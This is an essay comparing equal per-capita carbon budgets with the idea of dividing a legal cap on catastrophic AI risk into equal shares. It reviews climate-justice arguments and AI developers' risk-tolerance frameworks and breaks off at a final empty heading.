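# Can the right to impose catastrophic AI risk be divided into equal shares, as carbon budgets are?

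## Carbon shares, AI risk limits and the question of equal shares

A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit if global warming is to stay below a chosen level. Because the total is fixed, each tonne that one country emits leaves less for the others. Governments and philosophers have argued for decades about how to divide it. One answer, the equal per-capita view, gives every living person the same amount, so a country's share is its population divided by the world's. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024), which compares ways of dividing global environmental limits, gives this formula and lists competing rules, including grandfathering, which favours those who already emit most, and division by ability to pay.

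Climate ethicists who defend equal shares usually start from ownership. Air, oceans, forests and soils absorb or hold emitted carbon dioxide, and the climate debate treats their limited combined capacity as one resource, the carbon sink. The sink looks like a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep people from using it and each person's use leaves less for others. If the sink belongs to everyone, these ethicists argue, each person may use an equal share.

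The reasoning behind equal carbon shares might also apply to the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, or a catastrophe of that order. People who work on AI risk already talk about amounts of risk that a developer may use up, and some now propose legal caps on those amounts. Any such cap raises the question of who is entitled to impose the risk it allows.

### Risk as something a developer may spend

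Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, adapt methods from aviation and nuclear power for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They begin with a risk tolerance, the total risk from AI that society is willing to accept. Ideally, a tolerance sets a maximum probability of a given severity of harm over a given period. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a probability for a described scenario, such as a chance of no more than 10 percent per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

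They then suggest viewing the tolerance as a budget, which a developer may divide among risk scenarios as it chooses, up to the total. A company that cares most about coding ability might allocate more of its budget to scenarios of AI-enabled cyberattack. To check that it stays within the budget, the company translates the tolerance into pairs of measurements, so that if a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous capability, the safeguards must reach a certain strength. If the safeguards can't reach that strength, development stops until they can.

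A smaller-scale version appears in *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical method for monitoring the risk of an AI system while it runs. There the total budget *B* is the sum of the maximum allowable risks from datasets, hardware and models,

*B* = *B*(datasets) + *B*(hardware) + *B*(models),

and the system is acceptable only while its estimated risk stays at or below *B*.

Like a carbon budget, these budgets divide a total into parts. The parts go to capabilities or components, so how to divide them is a matter of good engineering and business strategy. Carbon shares raise a question of justice because they go to people, who can object to how much they receive.

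Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the total permitted risk through a democratically legitimate process, as happens in aviation. AI has no figure comparable to that of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,155 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked for a stated risk tolerance in the safety policies that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each policy on 65 criteria. No company stated its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and none documented a process for choosing one. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of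 dollars, but left unclear how probable a harm of that size it would accept. xAI set a threshold of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but no tolerance for losing control of an AI system. The reviewers graded only documents, and what the companies do in practice may be better or worse. They also graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. Still, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop report, likewise finds that thresholds across the field remain largely qualitative or tied to capabilities, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that nobody has turned into numbers.

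The climate argument therefore has a problem even before the question of fairness arises, because the companies creating the risk of AI catastrophe have not said what total risk they would accept. Climate negotiators disagree about how to divide the carbon budget, but scientists have at least estimated its size.

Some of their policies even conflict with the idea of a fixed total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a growing reliance on marginal risk, the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. Stelling and colleagues found marginal-risk clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. Under the Anthropic policy they reviewed, if another developer had already built a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards on the ground that it would add little risk. Such a clause can allow a developer to take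 more risk because a rival was careless, whereas under a carbon budget one emitter's heavy emissions leave less for everyone else. Anyone who wants to divide AI risk into shares therefore has to reject the marginal-risk approach.

### What there would be to divide

An AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction would be a public bad, meaning that it would harm everyone and one person's suffering would not reduce anyone else's. A rule could, however, divide permission to create the danger. The risk limit is the highest total probability of AI catastrophe that a rule would permit over a stated period. A risk share is the part of that probability that one person, state or developer may create.

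Imposing a risk means creating it for others, and exposure means being subject to a risk, whoever created it. A company in California that trains a dangerous model imposes risk on people as far away as a farmer in Malawi, and its own staff are exposed too. Equal risk shares would equalise permission to impose risk, but they would not spread exposure more evenly, because everyone is already exposed to an event that would kill everyone.

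The limit has to cover all projects together, for a reason Häggström (2025) gives in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction for the sake of advanced AI. If the head of a company applied that figure to one new model, the same reasoning would justify the next model, the one after it, and every competitor's. Häggström points out that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If each release carries an independent 2 percent risk, the probability of extinction passes 50 percent at the thirty-fifth release.

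Suppose that a rule permits a total probability of AI catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 per year, and that the world has 8.2 billion people. This limit is only an illustration. Nobody has proposed it, and it is not an estimate of the danger that AI now poses. Dividing it equally gives the following permissions.

| Holder | Part of world population | Permitted risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
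| India | about 18% | about 1 in 56,000 |
| United States | about 4% | about 1 in 250,000 |
| One person | 1 in 8.2 billion | about 1.2 in 100 trillion |

India's permission would be more than four times as large as that of the United States, although American companies build many of the most capable systems. As with carbon, the equal per-capita view ignores who currently uses the resource. One person's share, 1.2 in 100 trillion, is far too small to use alone, so shares would matter only if people pooled them, sold them or left their governments to hold them.

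The invented limit of 1 in 10,000 is lax by the standards of nuclear safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites the British rule that a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, while one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The invented limit is therefore at the edge of the unacceptable, and it applies to the death of everyone. Multiplying the probability by the population gives an average of 820,000 deaths a year. Häggström does the same calculation for a single model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, and gets 8,000 deaths. He gives the figure serious weight but does not let it settle the matter alone, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses.

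The limit is, however, extremely strict compared with current AI proposals. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, to cap the existential risk that each leading company may incur. The plan's example figure is 1 percent per month. A company that used its full allowance for one month would use up a hundred years of the invented limit.

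A stricter limit does not change the proportions. If the limit were ten times stricter, each country's allowance would be a tenth as large, but India would still hold 18 percent of the total.

### Proposals that come close

The AI Futures Project's plan is one reason the question matters now. Under the plan, outside assessors would judge each company's risk. In the version described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the government would also cap that risk. By enforcing such a cap, a government would decide how much danger a private company may create for people in every other country.

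The plan treats companies alike, but it does not divide a fixed total. Each company gets its own 1 percent monthly cap, so the total permitted risk rises with every new entrant. Gan converts monthly risk into yearly risk by adding the monthly rates and allowing for the fact that a catastrophe can happen only once. On that method, one company at the cap creates a risk of about 11 percent over a year. Three companies, the number in the AI Futures Project's worked example, would create about 30 percent if their monthly risks could simply be added. The plan gives people outside the companies no permission that they could use, sell or withhold.

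*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026), published on the World Economic Forum's website, does propose a true total. A regulator would cap the computing power available for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits under the cap. Independent evaluators would examine each developer's safeguards, and a developer with weak ones would need more permits for the same amount of computing. The plan is attractive because computing power is easy to meter, much as emissions are at a smokestack. But Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm", and a cap on computing power limits the probability of catastrophe only indirectly, at best. The permits would also go to developers rather than to people. Poorer countries would benefit through the auction revenue, part of which could pay for their own auditors and testing facilities.

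*Risk Contracts*, a post on the web forum LessWrong whose author called it a crackpot idea, is the nearest thing to a per-capita scheme. It describes tradable contracts for the risk of destroying the world, modelled on carbon permits. The holder of a contract would start with a small budget and subtract from it the probability that each action ends the world. Passing some of the budget to another agent, such as a newly built AI system, would use up extra budget to cover the chance that the new agent breaks the terms. When a reader asked how an agent should choose its own budget, the author replied that it shouldn't, and that the initial budgets would go to humans, for example 10⁻¹⁵ to each person alive in 2016. For the roughly 7.4 billion people alive that year, the budgets would total about 7 in a million.

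That is an equal division by headcount, and it deserves credit as the first such proposal, but it is a single line in a comment thread. The author gave no argument that people have a claim to equal budgets, and called the amount arbitrary. There appears to be no other published proposal for per-capita shares of AI risk. The idea has no established defence of its own and is best treated as an extension of the climate argument, so its strength depends on how many of the climate premises still hold when applied to catastrophic AI risk.

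### The rival answer

Many people will object to dividing up a right to impose catastrophic AI risk before asking whether the people at risk accept it. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches an opening drawbridge and asks his passengers, a family, whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers refuse. The driver at least asked, whereas the head of an AI company who releases a potentially catastrophic model has asked few or none of the eight billion people at risk.

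On this view, a danger to everyone needs everyone's agreement, and no division of permissions can replace it. The unanimity rule permits an act only if everyone affected agrees, which gives each of them a veto. It is as egalitarian as equal shares but gives people different powers. An equal share lets the farmer in Malawi create a 1.2-in-100-trillion risk each year, but gives her no say over what the other 8.2 billion people do with their shares. A veto lets her stop any of them from creating a risk, though she also needs their agreement to create one herself.

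Häggström does not endorse giving every person a veto. He takes up the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that this would in effect prohibit any project affecting large numbers of people. He asks instead for collective consent with democratic legitimacy, which would leave some people exposed to a risk they had voted against. In his view, such consent would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it. Writing in August 2025, he saw no sign of either. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also looks to public authority. Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that governments are neglecting their duty when they let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

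## The argument for equal shares of the atmosphere

The case for equal carbon shares, which any case for equal risk shares would have to draw on, began as a dispute over accounting. Around 1990 the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, calculated how much each country was adding to global warming and assigned a surprising amount of the blame to poor countries. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, objected in *Global warming in an unequal world* (1991). According to Down To Earth's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, the institute had credited each country with part of what the Earth's natural sinks absorb, in proportion to the country's emissions, so the biggest polluter got the biggest credit. Agarwal and Narain replied that the sinks are a global heritage and that everyone should benefit equally from what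 they absorb. They gave each country a quota in proportion to its population and compared its emissions with that quota.

The method of dividing credit for the carbon dioxide that sinks absorb greatly affects each country's net emissions. Suppose two countries together emit 200 units and the sinks absorb 100. The rich country has 10 million people and emits 150 units, while the poor one has 30 million people and emits 50. If credits are divided in proportion to emissions, the rich country gets 75 and the poor country 25, leaving net emissions of 75 and 25. If they are divided by population, the rich country gets only 25 and its net emissions rise to 125, while the poor country gets 75, which is more than it emits. Agarwal and Narain rejected the idea that developing countries must share the blame for global warming, calling it an example of environmental colonialism, and proposed a worldwide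 system of tradable permits.

Philosophers took up the idea. Singer (2006), in *Ethics and Climate Change*, treats climate change as an ethical issue because it involves distributing a scarce resource, the atmosphere's capacity to absorb waste gases without unwanted consequences. Torpman (2020), in *Isolationism and the equal per capita view*, names Peter Singer, Dale Jamieson, Robin Attfield and John Broome among those who propose equal division. In 2011 the political theorist Steve Vanderheiden wrote that most scholars commenting on the question defended some version of this view (quoted in McLaughlin 2024, *Global egalitarianism and climate change*).

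The argument has three premises.

1. The carbon sink has a limited capacity, and each person's use of it leaves less for others.
2. Nobody made the sink, and nobody has a prior claim to it.
3. When nobody has a special claim to something, people should share it equally.

A right to emit is a right to use the sink, so every person should have equal emission rights. These rights are permissions, so on most versions of the view people may sell any they don't use.

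### Scarcity

Few people in this debate deny that the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon emissions is scarce. The Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015) describes carbon emissions as "zero-sum globally". The size of the carbon budget depends on how confident people want to be of staying below a given temperature, but once they choose, the total is fixed.

Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, points out that the scarcity is unusual. People who overfish a river upstream harm those downstream by leaving them fewer fish to catch. A factory in Pittsburgh harms people in Tuvalu by helping to flood their country, not by stopping them from emitting. Its emissions leave less for other emitters only because people have limited total emissions to avoid the flooding.

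Bovens doesn't think this difference matters. Suppose there is plenty of farmland, but farming takes away countryside that people in a nearby city need for recreation. If the authorities stopped any further farming for the city's sake, he argues, they would have no more reason to redistribute the existing farms than if the land had run out. That seems right about how to divide a total once it exists. But it means that the carbon budget must first be set as a limit on harm to third parties before anyone can share it out.

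One advantage of treating the budget as a stock is that there is no need to show whom a person's emissions harm, which is hard because they may make no noticeable difference to the climate. E-International Relations' *Let's Be Rational* describes an approach that compares emissions to food, water or medical supplies in a shortage. On this approach, a person who takes more than her fair share acts wrongly even if no one can trace a harm to her.

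### Claims from territory

The premise that nobody has a prior claim to the sink has attracted more criticism. In a University of Bristol blog post, *Sharing the world's natural resources*, the philosopher Megan Blomfield argues that many defenders of equal shares focus on the wrong resource. They talk about the atmosphere, but oceans, soils and vegetation take up the carbon dioxide. Equal shares might be plausible for the ocean, which many people also regard as a global commons, but most soils and forests lie inside states. Brazil could argue that its people deserve larger allowances because the Amazon rainforest is a large sink, and Blomfield thinks international law would support the claim. Countries that preserve forests also give up other uses of the land, including solar power and biofuel crops.

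Defenders of equal shares can respond either by denying that states have these claims or by accepting the claims and explaining why emission rights should be equal anyway. Blomfield's later chapter, *Sharing the Global Emissions Budget* (2019), argues that both responses require a deeper account of who should have rights to the world's resources, so pointing out that nobody owns the sky is not enough.

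Most of the replies deny the special claims to the emissions sink. One such claim rests on attachment. A people may have lived in a forest and shaped it for centuries, so that the forest is now part of who they are. But their attachment is to the trees and the land, which stay where they are when the trees absorb a foreigner's carbon dioxide. McLaughlin notes that the political philosopher Chris Armstrong accepts that attachment can give people special claims to some natural resources but is sceptical of such claims to the emissions sink. It would also be impossible to reserve Brazilian trees for Brazilian emissions, because carbon dioxide mixes in the air before a tree absorbs it. Attachment is even less plausible for soil, which holds more carbon than vegetation and the atmosphere combined and often extends as far as eight metres down.

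A second claim to a larger share is based on work, such as planting forests or looking after soil. But most people who now live among the world's forests didn't plant them, and nobody knows how much carbon each country's land would absorb if humans had never touched it. The chance to earn a larger share this way also depends on luck, since a Qatari has almost no forest to look after and a Brazilian has plenty. Blomfield's point about the cost of preserving forests is stronger, but a country that bears this cost can receive money instead of emission rights.

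States also claim their natural resources as part of governing themselves. This may entitle each state to enough sink capacity to run decent institutions, but hardly to all the capacity inside its borders, since some states with working institutions already emit less than an equal share. Basing allowances on territory also raises a practical worry. Qatar has the highest emissions per person in the world and very little forest, whereas the Democratic Republic of the Congo has the lowest and is one of the most densely forested countries. If this pattern is common, territorial allowances would favor countries that can give up fossil fuels fairly easily over those for which it is hardest. Large emitters might then refuse any agreement, and rising seas and failed harvests could threaten self-government in vulnerable states more than losing some sink capacity would.

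Blomfield's best point is that states have long owned the fossil fuels under their land, and some have become rich from them, so it looks unfair to start sharing natural resources just when countries with forests would profit from owning them. Defenders of equal shares can answer that national ownership of fossil fuels was itself the mistake, and that the countries that lost by it should receive compensation. They can add that Russia, Canada and the United States have large reserves of fossil fuels and large forests, so extending national ownership to carbon sinks would reward them twice.

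These replies work against the particular claims, but they make the equal per-capita view less attractive. Its appeal was that people had to accept only that nobody owns the air. To defend it against Blomfield, its supporters have to reject or heavily qualify national ownership of the resources within a country's borders, which most governments would find much harder to accept. They may be able to deny national ownership only of carbon sinks, and not of resources such as diamond mines, because nobody has to cross a border or remove anything to use a forest's capacity to absorb carbon.

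### Claims from past use

Industrial countries might claim a larger share because they have used the atmosphere as a carbon sink for two centuries. Bovens develops a defence of this view, known as grandfathering, though he knows it is unpopular. He quotes the political philosopher Simon Caney's remark that he knows of no moral or political philosopher who defends it.

Bovens starts from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that people can acquire land from a commons by working it. They must leave "enough and as good" for others, which Bovens takes to mean that nobody ends up worse off, and must not take more than they can put to good use. Some people will acquire large plots, some small ones and some none, but Bovens sees nothing unfair in this if everyone has met both conditions.

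Bovens argues that early industrial countries acquired part of the sink in a similar way. The first steam engine in England made nobody in Tuvalu worse off. Later the sink began to run short, and further use would do harm. If people had noticed in time, they could have stopped the expansion and let existing users keep what they had, as the managers of a crowded lake might stop issuing boat licences without removing the boats already there. Bovens also mentions the European Union's fishing quotas, which are not equal per person and take account of how much each national economy depends on fishing.

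Bovens doesn't think that early use settles the matter. Suppose that an Indian was emitting one unit for every hundred that an American emitted when the sink began to run short. Bovens says that fixing that ratio for the future would border on "moral madness". He explains why with an example from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. Several people own wells in a dry region and compete to sell water. All the wells but one run dry, and its owner can now charge whatever he likes. Nozick thought that this might be permissible if the owner's good care had saved the well, but not if he had merely been lucky.

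Bovens concludes that people can lose even fairly acquired property if keeping it seriously harms others and they can't point to their own good care of it. Someone who can't get a boat licence can take up another hobby or drive to another lake, but a country without emission rights may stay poor in almost every respect. People who inherit a share of the sink from early industrialists can also take little credit for taking good care of it. He therefore recommends unequal shares that gradually become more equal, with rich countries also paying for what they emitted after the sink began to run short.

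That defends a slow transition, but it doesn't show that shares should stay unequal, and many supporters of equal shares draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. Under what Caney calls the history-sensitive version of the equal per-capita view, countries that emitted more than an equal share in the past get less in future. Broome accepts this version, and Torpman thinks it the more plausible one. Bovens thinks two centuries of emissions give a country a partial claim to go on emitting, whereas Torpman thinks they are a reason to reduce its allowance. The strength of the claim depends on when emissions began to do harm, which Bovens admits he doesn't know. He only conjectures that today's inequalities had roughly taken shape by then. If the harm began long before those inequalities took shape, the industrial countries lose most of their claim.

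### Dividing one good apart from the others

Even if nobody has a prior claim to the sink, it doesn't follow that people should share it equally. Supporters often treat equality as the obvious default. Broome, whom Torpman quotes, finds it obvious that nobody has a stronger claim to the sink than anyone else. Vanderheiden gives more of an argument, drawing on Charles Beitz. Beitz argued in 1979 that the uneven distribution of natural resources among countries is arbitrary, like the distribution of talent among people, and that the benefits should be redistributed. Vanderheiden thinks the atmosphere is an easier case than oil or gold because it isn't located in any country.

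Caney objects that people want emission rights only as a means to things like heat, food and transport, which they can often get in other ways. An Icelander with geothermal heating and few permits may be as well off as a Pole with a coal boiler and many permits. If justice concerns each person's "total package" of goods, Caney argues, there is no reason to apply a separate principle to emission rights alone. Critics call the equal per-capita view isolationist for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* agrees, calling the attempt to apply principles of justice to climate change in isolation "misguided and quixotic" because climate policies also affect land use, food, health and poverty.

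The legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach raise a more practical objection. They point out that some poor countries have very high emissions per person, and that equal shares could hurt them badly.

Torpman first replies that people can't always replace emissions with something else, since growing food and transporting water cause emissions, and people emit carbon dioxide even by breathing. He recognises that critics could accept this and ask only for a guaranteed minimum, so this reply doesn't justify equal shares. His better reply is that emission permits are a poor tool for correcting other inequalities. A government would have to know what each person has and needs, and how well each can turn emissions into well-being. Money is easier to use. Posner and Weisbach themselves say that if there are better ways to redistribute wealth than a climate treaty, governments should use those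 instead.

Torpman would therefore divide permits equally and deal with the remaining inequalities through taxes or similar methods. In his example, people in Bangladesh emit about half a tonne each per year. Under the version that takes past emissions into account, they would receive far more permits than they use and could sell the surplus to pay for what they need.

This shows that equal permits are compatible with Caney's concern for the whole package if governments make the other transfers. But unequal permits would also be compatible with it if governments adjusted the transfers to match. So Torpman has defended equal shares against a charge of unfairness but has not shown that fairness requires them.

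McLaughlin offers a more positive reason for equal shares. Many people believe that the early industrial countries used too much of the sink and now owe something to the rest of the world. McLaughlin calls the reasoning behind this belief the Fair Share View. On this view, total use of a resource has a limit, each party has a fair share within that limit, and a party that exceeds its share is liable for at least some of the costs of overuse. Dividing the limit equally would set the size of each share. Anyone who denies, as Caney does, that there are fair shares of emissions can't say who has exceeded theirs. McLaughlin points out that Caney's earlier argument for making polluters pay relied on the idea of a fair share.

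That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to abandon fair shares but keep the idea of carbon debt. It is less serious for someone willing to give up both, who could say that rich countries should pay because they can afford to, or because of colonialism and other injustices, rather than because they exceeded a quota that didn't exist at the time. Even if assigning responsibility requires some account of fair shares, the shares might be unequal. McLaughlin himself does not fully defend equal shares.

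### Necessities and luxuries

Henry Shue's distinction between subsistence emissions and luxury emissions raises a different doubt about equality. A family that burns wood to cook dinner and a tourist who flies to a beach resort both emit carbon dioxide, but it would be unfair to make the family give up a necessity so that the tourist can keep a luxury. Under equal shares, every tonne counts the same, whatever it is for. A 2010 collection on climate ethics included Shue's essay on the distinction, Singer's *One Atmosphere* and a paper on Greenhouse Development Rights, a framework that Paul Baer and colleagues present as fairer than equal per-capita rights.

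Torpman answers that equal shares may protect necessities well enough. If the carbon budget can cover everyone's basic needs, an equal share will usually cover each person's, and the history-sensitive version gives extra permits to most of the countries where needs are greatest. He accepts that nobody yet knows whether the budget is large enough, since that depends on how quickly societies stop using fossil fuels.

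If an equal share doesn't cover basic needs, Shue's view is more plausible than strict equality. People in a cold country with no clean fuel, for example, might need more than an equal share to keep warm. Supporters of equal shares can allow for this by guaranteeing everyone a minimum first and dividing only the remainder equally. Total shares would no longer be equal, but the argument from common ownership would still apply to the part of the budget that nobody needs for survival.

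### The premises of a parallel argument about AI risk

Climate ethicists have argued mostly about prior claims and equality. They could take for granted that people may emit something, because nobody can live without emitting, and that a tonne of carbon dioxide from one country adds to a tonne from another. Someone who wanted to defend equal risk shares in the same way would have to state and defend the equivalent assumptions about risk too. The argument would need the following premises.

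1. There is a risk limit, and each person, state or developer that creates part of the permitted risk leaves less for others to create.
2. It is possible to add up the risks from different AI projects and to divide the total, so that a risk share has a definite size.
3. Within the limit, people may impose a risk of catastrophe on others who haven't agreed to it, as people may emit within the carbon budget.
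4. Nobody has a prior claim to a larger share, whether because the computers stand on their territory or because they began developing AI first.
5. When nobody has a special claim to a permission of this kind, people should share it equally, and they may divide it separately from money, security and the benefits of AI.
6. Nobody needs to impose AI risk so badly, as people need subsistence emissions, that their need should come before equality.

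## Using a resource and being exposed to a danger

One objection to extending the carbon argument to AI is that people use the carbon sink, whereas they are merely exposed to the danger of an AI catastrophe. A person can use her share of permitted emissions, as she can use her share of the water from a well, but she has no reason to want a fair share of the risk of being killed.

Climate change, however, involves both using a resource and exposing people to a danger. Emitters use the sink, but the warming they cause also affects people who emitted almost nothing, and governments limit emissions because of that danger. Carbon budgets are even defined by the probability of keeping warming below a given limit. So if equal shares make sense for carbon, the danger of an AI catastrophe doesn't by itself rule them out for AI.

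### Carbon budgets as limits on risk

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that from the start of 2026 people could emit another 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have a 50 percent chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. For an 83 percent chance, the budget is 30 billion tonnes, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory*, which draws on the same data. The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025. At that rate, the larger budget would last a little over three years and the smaller one less than nine months.

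The choice of probability therefore changes everyone's share. If 8.2 billion people divide the budget equally, each gets about 16 tonnes under the larger budget and less than 4 under the smaller one.

The probability comes from uncertainty about how strongly the Earth responds to carbon dioxide. Warming is nearly proportional to total carbon dioxide emissions, and the middle estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C over the decade from 2016 to 2025, and Forster and colleagues expect methane and other pollutants to add another 0.10°C. Under a 1.5°C limit, that leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide, or about 360 billion tonnes counted from the middle of the decade. People had emitted 213 billion tonnes of that by the end of 2025, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost use up about 7 billion more, leaving roughly the published 130 billion. If the Earth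 responds more strongly than the middle estimate, the true budget is smaller.

The stated probabilities cover only this uncertainty and leave out others, such as how much warming past emissions have yet to cause. When Forster and colleagues include more unknowns, some budgets for a high chance of staying under a low warming limit fall below zero, which would mean the world is already committed to passing that limit.

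We can also use the two budgets to express emissions as risk. Emitting the extra 100 billion tonnes raises the chance of passing 1.5°C from 17 percent to 50 percent. An equal share of that extra amount is about 12 tonnes per person, which adds, on average, about 4 in 100 billion to the chance. A carbon share therefore already permits its holder to slightly increase the probability of a harm that other people will suffer. A share of AI risk would grant much the same permission, but for a far worse harm.

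The amount to divide also depends on how much warming people will accept and what chance they will take of exceeding it. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists the budgets from that year's edition of an annual scientific report. The budget was 170 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying under 1.5°C and 1,055 billion, about six times as much, for an even chance of staying under 2°C. The newest figure in that series, from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, is 150 billion tonnes for 1.5°C. To set an AI risk limit, someone would likewise have to decide which outcomes count as a catastrophe and how probable they may be.

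*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, classifies ocean fish stocks as a common good, also called a common-pool resource. It classifies a stable climate as a public good, because one country can benefit from it without reducing the benefit to others. It suggests that the safe development of advanced AI may also be a public good.

A stable climate is a public good and its loss a public bad, but the emissions allowed under a chosen limit are a common good, because emitters can use them up. Similarly, safety from AI catastrophe is a public good, but once a rule sets a risk limit, developers can use up the risk it allows. In both cases, people can divide only the permission to cause the harm, because everyone shares the harm itself.

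### The well and the dam

Suppose a village of 100 people depends on a well that yields 10,000 litres a day, so an equal share is 100 litres each. If one villager takes 1,090 litres, the other 99 have only 90 litres each, and they can complain that she has taken their water.

Suppose the village lies below a dam, and the rock in the dam contains silver. Any resident may drill for it and keep what she finds. Each hole has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting the dam and drowning everyone. The villagers decide to accept a total chance of about 1 percent a year, which allows 100 holes if we add the chances. They divide the holes equally, so each resident may drill one.

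If one resident drilled all 100 holes instead, everybody's chance of drowning would still be 1 percent. Her neighbours could complain that she had taken all the silver, but not that she had put them in more danger than equal drilling would have. Dividing the holes differently only changes who gets rich, unlike dividing the well differently, which changes who goes thirsty.

Leaving a share unused also has different effects. A villager who leaves her water in the well leaves more for others to drink, while one who doesn't use her permission to drill makes everyone slightly safer, including herself, as long as nobody else uses it.

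Dividing the drilling equally can also leave every villager worse off. Suppose a hole yields 500 coins' worth of silver, and each villager would want 10 coins to put up with the danger from one hole. Each has a good reason to drill, since she gains 500 coins and adds a danger she would accept for only 10. But when all 100 drill, each gains 500 coins and faces the danger from 100 holes, for which she would want 1,000. Although they have treated each other as equals, each is 500 coins worse off than if nobody had drilled.

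If each hole yielded 2,000 coins, everyone would gain on balance. So the villagers can't tell from the equality of the shares whether to allow any drilling. They hardly need to ask whether to allow any use of the well, because they would die without water.

Blomquist and colleagues describe the same incentive among AI developers. A company pays the full cost of its safety measures, but most of the benefit goes to people outside the company, so companies will tend to do too little on safety. The driller is in a similar position because she keeps all the silver but bears a hundredth of the danger.

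Carbon emissions resemble the dam in how the harm spreads, and the well in why people want a share. A defender of equal risk shares could argue that the resemblance to the dam is enough, and that if climate ethicists accept equal permissions to endanger others through carbon emissions, they should accept them for AI too. Whether this argument succeeds depends on how much of the appeal of equal carbon shares comes from the features carbon has in common with the well.

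### What nature absorbs

The ocean and land absorb a large part of the carbon dioxide people emit. Friedlingstein and colleagues (2026), in *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, estimate that human activity released 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon in 2025, counting only the weight of the carbon in the carbon dioxide. The ocean took up 3.2 billion tonnes and the land 3.6 billion, together 58 percent of the total.

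Nothing in nature absorbs part of the danger from a badly designed AI system. Safeguards may reduce the danger, but developers have to build them, and each safeguard belongs to the developers who built it.

Absorption by the ocean and land makes every tonne of carbon dioxide less harmful, but it doesn't provide a stock of harmless tonnes for people to share. Emissions therefore don't differ from AI risk in being partly harmless. The estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes already allows for this absorption, and since warming is nearly proportional to total emissions, the first tonne of a carbon budget warms the planet about as much as the last. The carbon dioxide that the ocean takes up also makes seawater more acidic.

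The amount absorbed also varies. The land took up a record amount in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), after the El Niño of 2023–24 weakened its uptake. El Niño is a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean that changes weather around the world. Scientists expect the current one to weaken the land's uptake again in 2027.

The two cases still differ in kind, because the argument for equal carbon shares starts from a natural resource. Even Blomfield, who criticizes that argument, accepts in *Sharing the Global Emissions Budget* that climate change results from the overuse of a global commons. There is no natural stock of permissible AI danger. A risky project uses up an allowance, set by a rule, for endangering other people, and it is much less obvious that anyone owns that allowance.

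### Whether anything runs out

People can keep emitting after they have used up a carbon budget, whereas they can't keep drawing water from a dry well. Climate Change Tracker expects the budget for an 83 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C to run out during 2026, and the Global Carbon Project forecasts emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for that year, slightly more than the year before.

Bovens argued that one country's emissions leave less for others only because people have chosen to limit the total. The same is true of AI risk. Without an enforced limit, a reckless developer in one country doesn't prevent a developer elsewhere from being just as reckless, but under a limit, the first developer's risk leaves less room for the second. Someone who rejects risk shares because only a rule makes them scarce would therefore have to reject carbon shares as well.

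Carbon budgets also depend on revisable judgements, as any estimate of AI risk would. The latest budgets from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, start from 2020. Since then, the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C has fallen by 370 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, to 130 billion, but people emitted only about 250 billion. Most of the rest of the fall came from better models and new temperature data. Revisions can also raise a budget. The 130 billion tonnes is unchanged from a year earlier, although people emitted another 42 billion in the meantime, because scientists found that human activity had warmed the planet less than they expected.

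Carbon emissions and AI risk still differ physically in how long their effects last. The warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide persists, so emissions from 1950 still count against the total. An annual limit on AI risk could start afresh each year if the previous year's projects had ended safely. The old danger would carry over only if last year's systems were still running or someone had copied them. This is a difference of degree, and it affects how the shares would work more than whether they should be equal.

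### Going over the limit

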